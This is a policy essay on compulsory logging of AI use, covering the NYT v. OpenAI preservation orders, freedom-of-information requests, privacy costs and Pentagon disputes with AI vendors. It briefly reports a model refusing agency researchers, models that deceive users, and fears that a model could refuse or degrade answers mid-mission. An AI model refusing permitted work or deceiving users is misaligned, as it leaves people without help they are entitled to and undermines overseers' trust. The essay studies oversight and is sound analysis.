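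Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, and the report relies on hypothetical scenarios and the history of ordinary coups. Davidson put the chance of one in the United States at about 10%, but called the figure "very made up". The case for keeping records doesn't depend on an exact figure, since the same logs could expose lesser abuses of power.

### Recording private use

The simplest argument for recording private use is that investigators need to know what happened. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's files, they will want a record of each step it took, but a company that keeps records voluntarily may already have deleted them. A compulsory minimum retention period would mean the evidence still existed when someone noticed the damage.

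Developers can also use logs to connect requests that look harmless one at a time, which is Anthropic's reason for keeping data from its most capable models. But each developer sees only its own service, and a careful criminal could split a project between three services. If all three developers had to keep logs, an investigator with the right legal authority could at least combine them.

Voluntary records seem least dependable when companies deploy models internally. Stix and colleagues warn that a company secretly using its best systems to speed up its own research could gather a great deal of power before outsiders noticed. They recommend rules on which employees may use such systems and for what, an internal team to monitor use, and a board to oversee deployment decisions. They also propose that companies share information about the systems' abilities and safeguards with government agencies,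 perhaps in exchange for energy or help with security.

All of this is advice to companies, and an executive who wanted unmonitored access would be in a good position to ignore it. A legal duty would be harder to ignore, and legislators might be able to create one using existing legal terms. Stix and colleagues examined more than twenty enacted or proposed legal texts from the US and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use.

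Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could keep a second set of records. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose legally requiring these companies to secure AI systems, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Their case study was Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, through which the US had begun to develop record-keeping requirements for cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

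The advantage of using cloud companies' records is that neither the developer nor the user keeps them. A cloud company's billing data would show who rented a large number of chips and for how long, even if the customer deleted everything else. It would not normally show what anyone asked a model, unless the company also sold access to models, as Amazon does. A developer that runs its models in its own data centres would have no outside company to keep the records. Privacy is also a concern. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, warns that governments could require cloud companies to hand over more than usage and transaction data.

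### What federal-record status would change

The US Federal Records Act defines a federal record as information that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and preserves, or should preserve, as evidence of government activity or for its informational value. An agency needs a schedule approved by the National Archives to destroy federal records, but not to delete other information.

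AI logs mostly fall outside this protection. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, sent to agencies on 21 August 2026, says that using an AI platform does not by itself create federal records. Text on a vendor's servers does not necessarily count as "received" by the agency. Prompts and answers are likely to become records once an agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business, and each agency decides this for itself.

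In one example from the guidance, an employee asks an AI system questions for a white paper, then changes the paper's subject and never uses the answers. Her saved questions are probably not records. In another example, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. When its security staff suspect an employee, capture the log of his activity and use it to investigate him, that log becomes a record.

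This makes sense for ordinary paperwork but works badly for detecting abuse. An agency that suspects nothing can delete its logs, so the evidence is most at risk before anyone has noticed the wrongdoing. Forethought's proposal would instead make the log a federal record from the start, whether or not anyone had a use for it.

Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reports that "uses" of commercial programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT are probably not records. This overstates the exclusion in the National Archives guidance, which covers only the software itself. A ChatGPT answer that an official saves and relies on can still be a record.

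A law that made the logs federal records would also have to set a retention period for them, or agencies could legally destroy much of the content before long. Existing schedules let agencies destroy "transitory" records, which they need for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, as soon as they have no further use for them. Agencies can also destroy "intermediary" records once they have produced the record that those helped to create. Suppose an official has a model search surveillance reports for the organisers of a protest, then writes a memo from the results. The National Archives would expect the agency to keep the memo under whatever schedule covers such memos, but the prompts might count as intermediary, and the agency could then delete them on the day the official finished the memo.

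Record status could also help outsiders who want to see the logs. Forethought suggests that campaigners file systematic requests for the government's AI usage logs under the Freedom of Information Act. That Act has its own test for what an agency must release and exempts properly classified information. Only people with security clearances, such as judges, congressional committees and auditors, could read the logs for intelligence and much military work.

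### A British minister's ChatGPT history

In Britain, a freedom-of-information request has already led to the release of a minister's conversations with a chatbot. In January 2025, someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for Peter Kyle's complete ChatGPT history. Kyle, then the technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused the request on 11 February. Its *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) explains that the account mixed official and personal chats, and that the law covered only the official ones. The export from OpenAI included a file of metadata, and the department calculated that converting it and picking out the official material would exceed the legal cost limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. It suggested asking for a plain-text copy of the official prompts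 and answers instead. A request in those words arrived the same day, and the department released the chats on 11 March.

*Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (Willison, 2025) reports that *New Scientist* obtained Kyle's ChatGPT records under freedom of information law. The magazine believed this was the first test anywhere of whether such laws cover chatbot conversations. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reported that he had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what "antimatter" and "quantum" meant. These questions were mild, but the records let the public see what a minister had asked a commercial product while he was responsible for policy on it.

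The request succeeded because ChatGPT had saved the conversations. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has since confirmed in its May 2026 guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, that work prompts and answers are subject to freedom of information law if a public body holds them. If a tool keeps past conversations, staff must search it when a request covers them, and should move official material into a formal records system with set retention periods.

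The law doesn't help if prompts aren't recorded. Thousands of British civil servants have used Redbox, a chatbot the government built for them. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) recounts that departments told *New Scientist* they keep no record of the prompts. If Kyle had put the same questions to Redbox, the department would apparently have had no prompts to release.

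## The case against compulsory recording

Opponents of compulsory recording argue that records of everyone's AI use would expose people more thoroughly than phone records do, and that thieves, litigants and governments would all want to read them. The records would include personal chats, which the British government could leave out when it released Peter Kyle's. Opponents expect people who know about the records to stop asking AI about embarrassing or controversial subjects. They also think that complying with the law would be expensive, especially for small companies, and that anyone who can run a model on their own computer could easily avoid it.

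The closest thing to a trial of compulsory recording came in 2025, when an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have deleted. The judge wanted to preserve evidence for a copyright lawsuit, not to detect misuse, but for four and a half months most ChatGPT users could not permanently delete their conversations.

### What people tell a chatbot

A phone company's records might show that a woman rang a clinic and then her sister. Her prompts might include the diagnosis, her questions about the treatment and her reasons for not telling her husband.

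In its formal objection to the court's order, OpenAI (2025) said its users' chats include household budgets, wedding vows, trade secrets and questions about a relative's illness. It described the chats as ranging "from the mundane to the intimate", borrowing a phrase from *Riley v. California*, a Supreme Court case about searching mobile phones. This description is hard to dispute, even though OpenAI was defending itself in a lawsuit and had its own reasons for wanting to keep less data.

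Business customers also object that compulsory recording could make them break promises to their clients. Legal research companies send their clients' questions through OpenAI's API and rely on OpenAI's deletion policy when they make promises to those clients. If a law forced OpenAI to keep the text for longer, a law firm could find that it had misled its own clients even though its practices hadn't changed.

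Ansari also sees privacy as a particular problem for rules on AI use. Unlike monitoring how a company trains a model, monitoring individual queries gives a government information about the people who typed them.

The privacy argument is much weaker for officials at work, who have little claim to keep their work prompts from an inspector, although the prompts may contain other people's secrets. In its objection, OpenAI mentions Minnesota's state translation office as a user of its models. If such an office had to log everything, the log could include whatever residents had written to the state. An inspector with the right clearance could read the log under strict rules, but releasing it to the public would harm the residents more than the officials.

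### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that OpenAI had trained its models on Times articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduced some of them for users. Several other publishers brought similar suits. The plaintiffs wanted to see what ChatGPT had told people, but OpenAI was deleting some of the evidence under its usual 30-day policy for temporary and deleted chats.

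In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything and asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI hadn't committed to doing so, and the newspapers had told her that the number of deleted chats was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

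Wang worried that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete those chats afterwards, so the remaining chats would show less of this use than the full set. Supporters of compulsory logs likewise worry that people who misuse AI might delete the evidence.

OpenAI replied on 3 June that the newspapers had no evidence for this theory. It already kept tens of billions of chats, which it thought was plenty for a representative sample. It said the newspapers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved was irrelevant to their claims. OpenAI also pointed out that API customers can't delete particular logs to hide what they have done. Wang still kept the API in the order.

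The court also had OpenAI compare deleted chats with retained ones. The result would be useful well beyond copyright law because it might show whether people with something to hide delete more. But lawyers redacted it in the public copy of a later court filing.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order to keep deleted chats covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero data retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. A large law firm using Enterprise could therefore delete its chats as usual, while OpenAI had to keep the deleted chats of a solo lawyer using Plus.

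The order ended because the parties settled this dispute, though the lawsuit continued. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* describes the agreement, which the court approved on 9 October 2025. It ended the general duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to preserve data for accounts that the parties had listed by internet domain. That October, OpenAI was still storing some chats from April to September. These could include a conversation that a user in the United States had deleted in July, but not one deleted by a user in Germany.

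Wang had put off deciding whether the order was proportionate until she knew more, and OpenAI had to store the chats in the meantime. That protects evidence, since permanently deleted chats can't be restored, but users bear the privacy risk for months before anyone decides whether the benefit justifies the risk. Some users objected to the order and tried to join the case, but the court refused on procedural grounds.

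### Twenty million chats for the newspapers

The chats the newspapers eventually received came from records OpenAI ordinarily kept, partly so that users could look back at old conversations. The preservation order did not itself give the newspapers access to any chats.

According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times demanded 1.4 billion chats in May 2025. The newspapers later requested 120 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the newspapers accepted as a first step. In October, OpenAI proposed to search this sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work.

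Wang rejected that proposal in her *Order* of 7 November. She found that users had enough protection, because OpenAI was removing identifying details and a court order already restricted what the lawyers could do with the material. She also cited a California case in which another judge had directed Anthropic to produce a full sample of five million records.

OpenAI (2025) appealed on 24 November, arguing that more than 99.99% of the 20 million chats were unrelated to the newspapers' claims about ChatGPT's answers, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that the other chats mattered to OpenAI's fair use defence. That defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT harms the market for journalism, and ordinary conversations could help to show whether people use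 it in place of a newspaper.

OpenAI had compared its users to people whose phone calls investigators had recorded. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought the comparison failed because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. His reasoning would presumably apply to a compulsory log too, since people would still choose to type their prompts. But that choice would mean less if the law forbade them to delete anything and every large provider had to follow the same rule.

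Removing identifying details was also difficult. A chat can identify someone without a name or address, for example by describing an unusual illness and a small workplace. OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per chat. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Anyone inspecting a compulsory log would face the same trade-off, because the details needed to understand a conversation often also identify the user.

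Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

This history supports the opponents' claim that people will find new uses for stored data. Chats that users had saved for convenience became evidence about the economics of newspapers. A compulsory log would extend that risk to chats that users now delete. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI's chief executive has proposed a privilege for conversations with AI, similar to the one that lets clients keep conversations with their lawyers out of court. This would have helped OpenAI's users here, but unless it had exceptions, it could also keep a log from an investigator looking into serious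 abuse.

In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) claim that OpenAI kept deleting chats despite a direct order to stop, and so had to replace over a million chats in the 20 million sample. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI denies breaking the order. An OpenAI spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the New York Times of invading users' privacy. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the publishers were still waiting in November for a ruling that could decide the copyright claims without a trial. Whoever is right, lawyers on both sides spent more than a year arguing in court about what one company had kept. A regulator would have to check many companies, often without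 an opposing party who knew what to ask for.

### Theft, self-censorship and cost

A thief can't steal a chat that the provider has permanently deleted. The longer a company must keep its records, the more a single break-in can expose, and the more a government can demand if it later decides to investigate its critics. Wang's instruction to "segregate" the data added a risk by requiring OpenAI to gather the chats that people had most wanted to delete. OpenAI put them in a separate secure system that only a small legal and security team could open. The lawsuit doesn't show how well such a store would withstand an attack, so this objection rests on the general danger of keeping large amounts of private information.

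Self-censorship is harder to observe, because a person who decides not to ask a chatbot about depression leaves no record. OpenAI told the court that people use ChatGPT more freely when they control what it keeps, and backed this with an employee's sworn statement. It also submitted examples of public complaints about the order, which show that some people were upset but not that anyone changed what they asked.

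Total usage would not show whether the order discouraged people from asking about sensitive subjects either. OpenAI claimed hundreds of millions of users in June 2025 and, in a later account of the lawsuit, over a billion a week. People evidently did not abandon its models because of the order, but they may have avoided particular subjects or never heard of the order. A better test would compare how often people asked about sensitive subjects before and after they learned that their chats would be kept, with similar users whom the order did not affect as a control group. Enterprise users would be a poor control because they use ChatGPT for work and their employers can already set how long chats are kept.

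The cost is also uncertain. OpenAI argued that full compliance with the order would take months of engineering work, but the exact time and price are redacted from the public version of its objection. The News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of exaggerating such difficulties. They say that when OpenAI told the court it would have to build tools to search its chats, it already had such tools and a collection of 78 million chats without identifying details. OpenAI denies misleading anyone about its ability to search. Lawmakers would be wise to consult an independent engineer before relying on a company's estimate.

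Logs take work to review as well as to store. An OpenAI engineer estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million chats would take one person three to four weeks, working on it a fifth of the time. The newspapers noted in October 2025 that processing the sample had already taken two and a half months, and the first version was unusable.

Some of these costs increase with the number of chats, but even a company with few customers has to build systems for finding records and controlling access to them. OpenAI can spread that expense over many customers. A start-up would pay much more per customer, and might rent a large company's model instead of running its own.

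### Moving to models that nobody logs

Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. No provider sees the prompts, and a user who doesn't want a log can turn logging off. Ansari treats this as a gap in the coverage of the controls he studied, because a commercial provider has to operate them. He cites another researcher, Gomes, who argues that restricting access to such models without also governing hardware would only move the risk elsewhere.

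If compulsory recording drove users to private models, the log would be less useful as well as less complete. A criminal planning a fraud has more reason to set up a private model than someone asking for a recipe, so the log could hold mostly harmless conversations. Some harmless users would leave too, such as doctors, or journalists with sources to protect.

The usefulness of compulsory records depends on which models people can run themselves. If a dangerous task needs a model that only a few companies offer, an abuser has to use one of their services and leave a record. That may change, because developers keep making more capable models that run on consumer hardware.

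Customers could also avoid a badly written law without leaving their provider. In the Times case, an Enterprise contract or a zero-retention agreement was enough to exempt them. A legislature that wanted complete logs would have to override those contracts, and hospitals, banks and law firms would object most strongly.

### Narrower forms of recording

Supporters of records can answer many of these objections by proposing to collect only metadata, set a short retention period, require investigators to get a warrant, or cover only the most capable models.

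Recording only metadata would keep people's words private, but it would have been of little use to the newspapers, which needed to know what ChatGPT had written. Metadata could still reveal a lot, for example if the account belonged to an addiction helpline. It could show investigators that one account had sent 50,000 automated requests overnight, but not whether the requests were for malware or translations.

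A short retention period limits how much a thief could find, but American companies often have to suspend routine deletion once someone sues them. The News Plaintiffs rely on this duty, citing *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 decision. A law that required providers to delete logs after 30 days would need to specify what happens when a court wants them kept longer. The law could bar private litigants from using any record that exists only because of it. That would prevent a repeat of the Times case, but some people with genuine claims against an AI company would lose evidence.

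Requiring a warrant would meet the objection about government access, since warrants restrain police and other investigators, but it wouldn't solve the problem of civil lawsuits. The newspapers obtained the chats without a warrant through discovery, the process by which each side in an American lawsuit can demand evidence from the other.

Confining the duty to powerful models would spare many small developers. It would do less to protect privacy, because the big consumer chatbots also use frontier models, and someone asking about her divorce may be using the same model as someone designing a virus. The threshold is also hard to set. Ansari describes research by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to build a highly capable system while staying below a limit on training compute. One is to use more computing power on each answer. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would otherwise require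 a model trained with 10²⁶ operations might need only 10²⁴ if the system samples many answers or reasons at greater length. A threshold of 10²⁶ would miss that system.

### Alternatives to a log

Opponents can also propose rules that don't depend on recording everyone. Incident reporting, for example, requires a company to explain failures after they happen and leaves ordinary users alone. But somebody has to notice the incident first. A police officer who uses a model to compile a file on a journalist doesn't cause a breakdown or an accident, and is unlikely to report himself. Even after an obvious failure, the conversations that led to it may be gone.

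Testing before release can reveal that a model helps with cyberattacks or deceives its users, and developers can fix some of these faults before anyone gets hurt. But investigators can't use it to find out what a particular customer later did with the model. Testers may also underestimate what the model will be able to do because, as Ansari notes, access to tools and memory can turn a modest model into a powerful agent. Some abuses require no forbidden ability, since an agency could use the same summarising skill to process tax complaints or to keep track of protesters.

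A compromise would be to preserve records only when there is a specific reason, such as a complaint or an alert from an automated check. The October 2025 agreement moved towards this by replacing the general duty to preserve records with a duty limited to listed accounts. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product, so that they can offer a court a narrower alternative to keeping everything.

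This would spare most people, but it can't recover what a provider deleted before the suspicion arose. Wang's first decision in the Times case had the same drawback. After she refused the newspapers' request in January 2025, OpenAI kept deleting chats under its normal policy until her order in May. If any of those chats would have helped the newspapers or cleared OpenAI, neither side can use them now.

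## The case for exempting defence and intelligence use

Supporters of a security exemption worry more about foreign enemies, and about private companies that want a say in how armies fight, than about the privacy of ordinary chats.

The case for exemption often mixes up three claims: that the public should not see records of defence and intelligence use, that the vendor supplying the model should not see them, and that nobody should have to keep them. An agency could keep a complete log and show it to neither the public nor the vendor, so a good argument for secrecy isn't necessarily a good argument for keeping no records.

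### What an enemy could learn from the logs

An analyst preparing for a possible war might ask a model which bridges in a valley can carry tanks, how long a radar takes to restart, and where a missile unit has probably gone. An enemy who read all three prompts would learn which valley the planners care about, how they might attack, and that they have lost track of the unit. A finished intelligence report contains the agency's conclusions, but the prompts also reveal what the agency doesn't know.

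Metadata can be dangerous too. In January 2018 an Australian student noticed that a map of exercise routes published by the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases where soldiers jogged. A metadata log might similarly show that a unit studying one country had tripled its use of a model overnight.

Gathering the logs in one place would make them a more attractive target for hackers. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A single store of every intelligence agency's prompts would be at least as attractive as those records.

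These risks are an excellent reason not to publish the logs, a good reason not to put them all in one database, and a weaker reason not to keep them. Critics can reply that each log could stay on the network where the work was done, at the same classification. Anyone who broke into that network would already find the intelligence reports and the war plan, although the log would add the analyst's doubts and dead ends. US agencies already accept some of this risk. After the soldier Chelsea Manning gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, President Obama's 2012 policy on insider threats required agencies to monitor what their staff do on classified networks.

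Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to correct mistakes. In *Locked Down*, an essay on the US government's growing control over AI, Leicht accepts that frontier models pose real security risks. But he expects that once important information becomes classified, intelligence agencies will argue that only they know enough to handle AI policy, and nobody outside will be able to check. He would divide oversight among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators, and protect whistleblowers. An agency could still keep its prompts secret under this arrangement, as long as some people outside the agency could read them.

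### Secrecy and the deterrence of adversaries

Supporters of an exemption also argue that secrecy helps to prevent wars. Sometimes it does, but it can also weaken deterrence of adversaries.

Secrecy strengthens deterrence when an enemy could easily counter a capability it understood. If a model finds submarines by detecting a faint pattern in sonar data, an enemy that learned the pattern could disguise it. Secrecy also helps when a capability is less effective than the enemy believes. A government might consider an attack less risky if it had read logs in which officers rejected half of a targeting model's suggestions.

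A weapon can't deter an enemy that has never heard of it. In August 1980 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that American engineers had learned to build aircraft that radar could barely detect. The Pentagon did not acknowledge its first stealth attack plane until 1988. It wanted the Soviet Union to know that such aircraft were possible, but not to learn how to detect them.

Governments can do the same with AI. Disclosure works best when the other side can do little with the information. A government that learns its rival can coordinate thousands of drones still needs expensive defences against them. But if it learns which flaw the rival's model has found in its software, it may be able to fix the flaw within a day.

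Visible restraint can also help, because deterrence requires the enemy to believe that it will be safe if it doesn't attack. A government that expected an AI-assisted first strike on its nuclear weapons might decide to use them early. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise can reassure a rival without revealing what anyone's models can do, but it is hard to verify because software doesn't show up in satellite images. Restraint could also weaken deterrence if the rival took it to mean that its opponent would respond slowly.

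These arguments leave open whether a government should keep sealed records for its own inspectors. A foreign government can't react to records it can't read, so they would harm deterrence only if they leaked or if keeping them made the armed forces slower or weaker. Both risks depend on how well the system is designed. The benefits to deterrence would also be modest. Sealed records might help a government establish that a strike was an accident, but a suspicious rival would still have to trust that government's account of what they contained.

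### Why the Pentagon objects to vendor control

A company that could read military prompts would know about operations before they happened, and its staff could leak them. If it could also block prompts, it might do so in the middle of a battle. Even if neither happened, an elected government would be sharing decisions about war with executives whom voters can't remove.

The America First Policy Institute makes the democratic version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It says decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor's power to withhold or put conditions on important technology is an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise said in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not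 a tech company".

The objection is strongest against a vendor's power to stop an operation. That power is separate from the ability to see what the military does, which Anthropic almost entirely lacked in its dispute with the Pentagon.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon used special models called Claude Gov under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't view the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the policy by technical means. A safeguard gave each prompt a risk score and recorded it, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the safeguard couldn't block anything.

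Claude Gov therefore already produced a small use log that its vendor, Anthropic, could not open. The drawback was that Anthropic would have had to learn from somebody else if the Pentagon had broken the ban on mass surveillance.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that a similar clause be included in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth said at a meeting on 24 February that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. Three days later President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

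Accounts differ on how much of a veto Anthropic wanted. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had suggested that the department phone them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander would understandably hate that. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. But the executive had raised it with a contractor, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company had no objection.

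Critics of vendor control and supporters of records can both be right, because the Pentagon could refuse ever to consult Anthropic and still keep every prompt for its own inspectors.

### Two courts on what a vendor can do

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. The California court ruled on 27 August 2026. By then, the government had largely retreated from its claim that Anthropic might have a secret way into Claude once it was on a military network, and the court found that Anthropic had no such access. It also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the designation did not meet the legal definition, which requires a risk of sabotage by an "adversary".

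The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic couldn't interfere with the model after delivery. The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

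Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission, and the majority thought this fear was reasonable. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

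The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. The California order describes what is apparently the same 2025 incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic fixed the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the D.C. Circuit also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates. But the California court had found that Claude can't receive updates like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before anyone uses it.

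A vendor's influence through training is still a concern, and hiding the Pentagon's prompts from the vendor does not reduce it. If a model gave worse answers about certain operations, the department would need examples of those answers to notice. The court's reasoning therefore supports the military keeping its own logs, although the case was not about logging.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Some former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, while the request was still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because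 it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as binding.

### OpenAI's agreement and the May 2026 contracts

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic. It accepted the clause Anthropic had refused, which allows use "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says that in return it got a better view of how the military uses its models.

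OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that the company prohibits: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that OpenAI controls. OpenAI says this setup lets it "independently verify" that the department respects the limits, partly by running and updating its own classifiers. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work on the project. OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke the terms.

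| | Anthropic's arrangement before the dispute | OpenAI's account of its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Broad, but no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with added language on surveillance and weapons |
| Who runs the safety checks | A limited safeguard on Claude Gov, whose scores Anthropic couldn't read | OpenAI |
| Vendor's staff | No direct view of use | Engineers and researchers with clearances |
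| How the vendor enforces its limits | By contract only | By classifiers, model training and contract |

An amendment OpenAI announced on 2 March prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The amendment's words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make records more important, because an analyst's prompts may be the best evidence of what she intended.

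OpenAI published selected clauses with its own explanation of them, but didn't specify who receives an alert when a classifier flags a prompt, whether its researchers may read that prompt, or how long anybody keeps it. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei reportedly dismissed the agreement's safety layer as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, but outsiders can't prove him wrong without seeing more of the contract or some of the records.

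Eight companies signed the May agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Vincent reports that the agreements cover "lawful operational use". That phrase limits what the department may do with the models but does not specify whether a vendor can check that the department complies.

### The June 2026 memorandum

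Trump signed a new policy on AI in national security on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces the Biden administration's policy and tells agencies to adopt frontier models quickly, from several suppliers. Its main rule on vendor control requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can:

- prevent the use of an AI system that people rely on for their missions,
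- disable or degrade it, or
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become terms in government contracts (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

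None of this forbids a vendor from monitoring use. A classifier that alerts its developer but can't block anything wouldn't prevent use or modify the system. OpenAI's arrangement is less clearly allowed, because a classifier that stops a prompt does prevent a use of the model. The Pentagon could say that it knew about the classifiers and approved them, but the grammar leaves it unclear whether approval permits anything except modification.

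The memorandum is vague about monitoring by the government itself. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. An agency would find it difficult to do this without keeping some data, but live monitoring that saved nothing might technically meet the requirement. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for respecting civil liberties, but the public text doesn't require them to keep use logs that would show whether they had.

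The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until early September, to issue a policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex. Either could require logs, though the public might never know about a requirement in the annex. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. A logging rule would answer part of that complaint because inspectors could compare what the memorandum promises with what agencies did.

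### Reasons to keep no record at all

Some military systems can't always send logs, but they can still record them. A submarine may be out of contact for weeks, and an enemy may jam a drone's radio. Airliners have carried flight recorders for decades, and investigators read them afterwards. A submarine could likewise store its AI prompts on board, and the crew could hand them over when it returned to port.

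A drone that crashes behind enemy lines is a harder case, because its log might contain the next target or show how it recognises a tank. Encrypting the log would help, but an enemy who has the drone has plenty of time to try to break the encryption. An agency could reasonably argue for recording very little on the device, or for deleting the log quickly. That argument wouldn't exempt most frontier model use, which takes place in data centres because the models are too large for small devices. OpenAI's agreement excludes such devices.

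Another common objection is that keeping records would slow work down. According to the memorandum, earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy". The objection would be serious if officers had to justify every prompt in writing or wait for a lawyer to approve it. But saving a copy of the text takes much less time than the model needs to write it, and a reviewer can read it a month later. Lawmakers could avoid most of the delay by requiring automatic recording for all uses and advance approval only for a few dangerous ones.

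Compulsory records might also discourage analysts from exploring unpopular possibilities, as they are supposed to do. An analyst who expects an inspector to read everything might not ask a model how an ally could betray the United States. Critics can answer that she already writes emails and drafts on a monitored network. A rule that let inspectors search the log only for suspected abuse would help, but she would have to trust inspectors to follow it.

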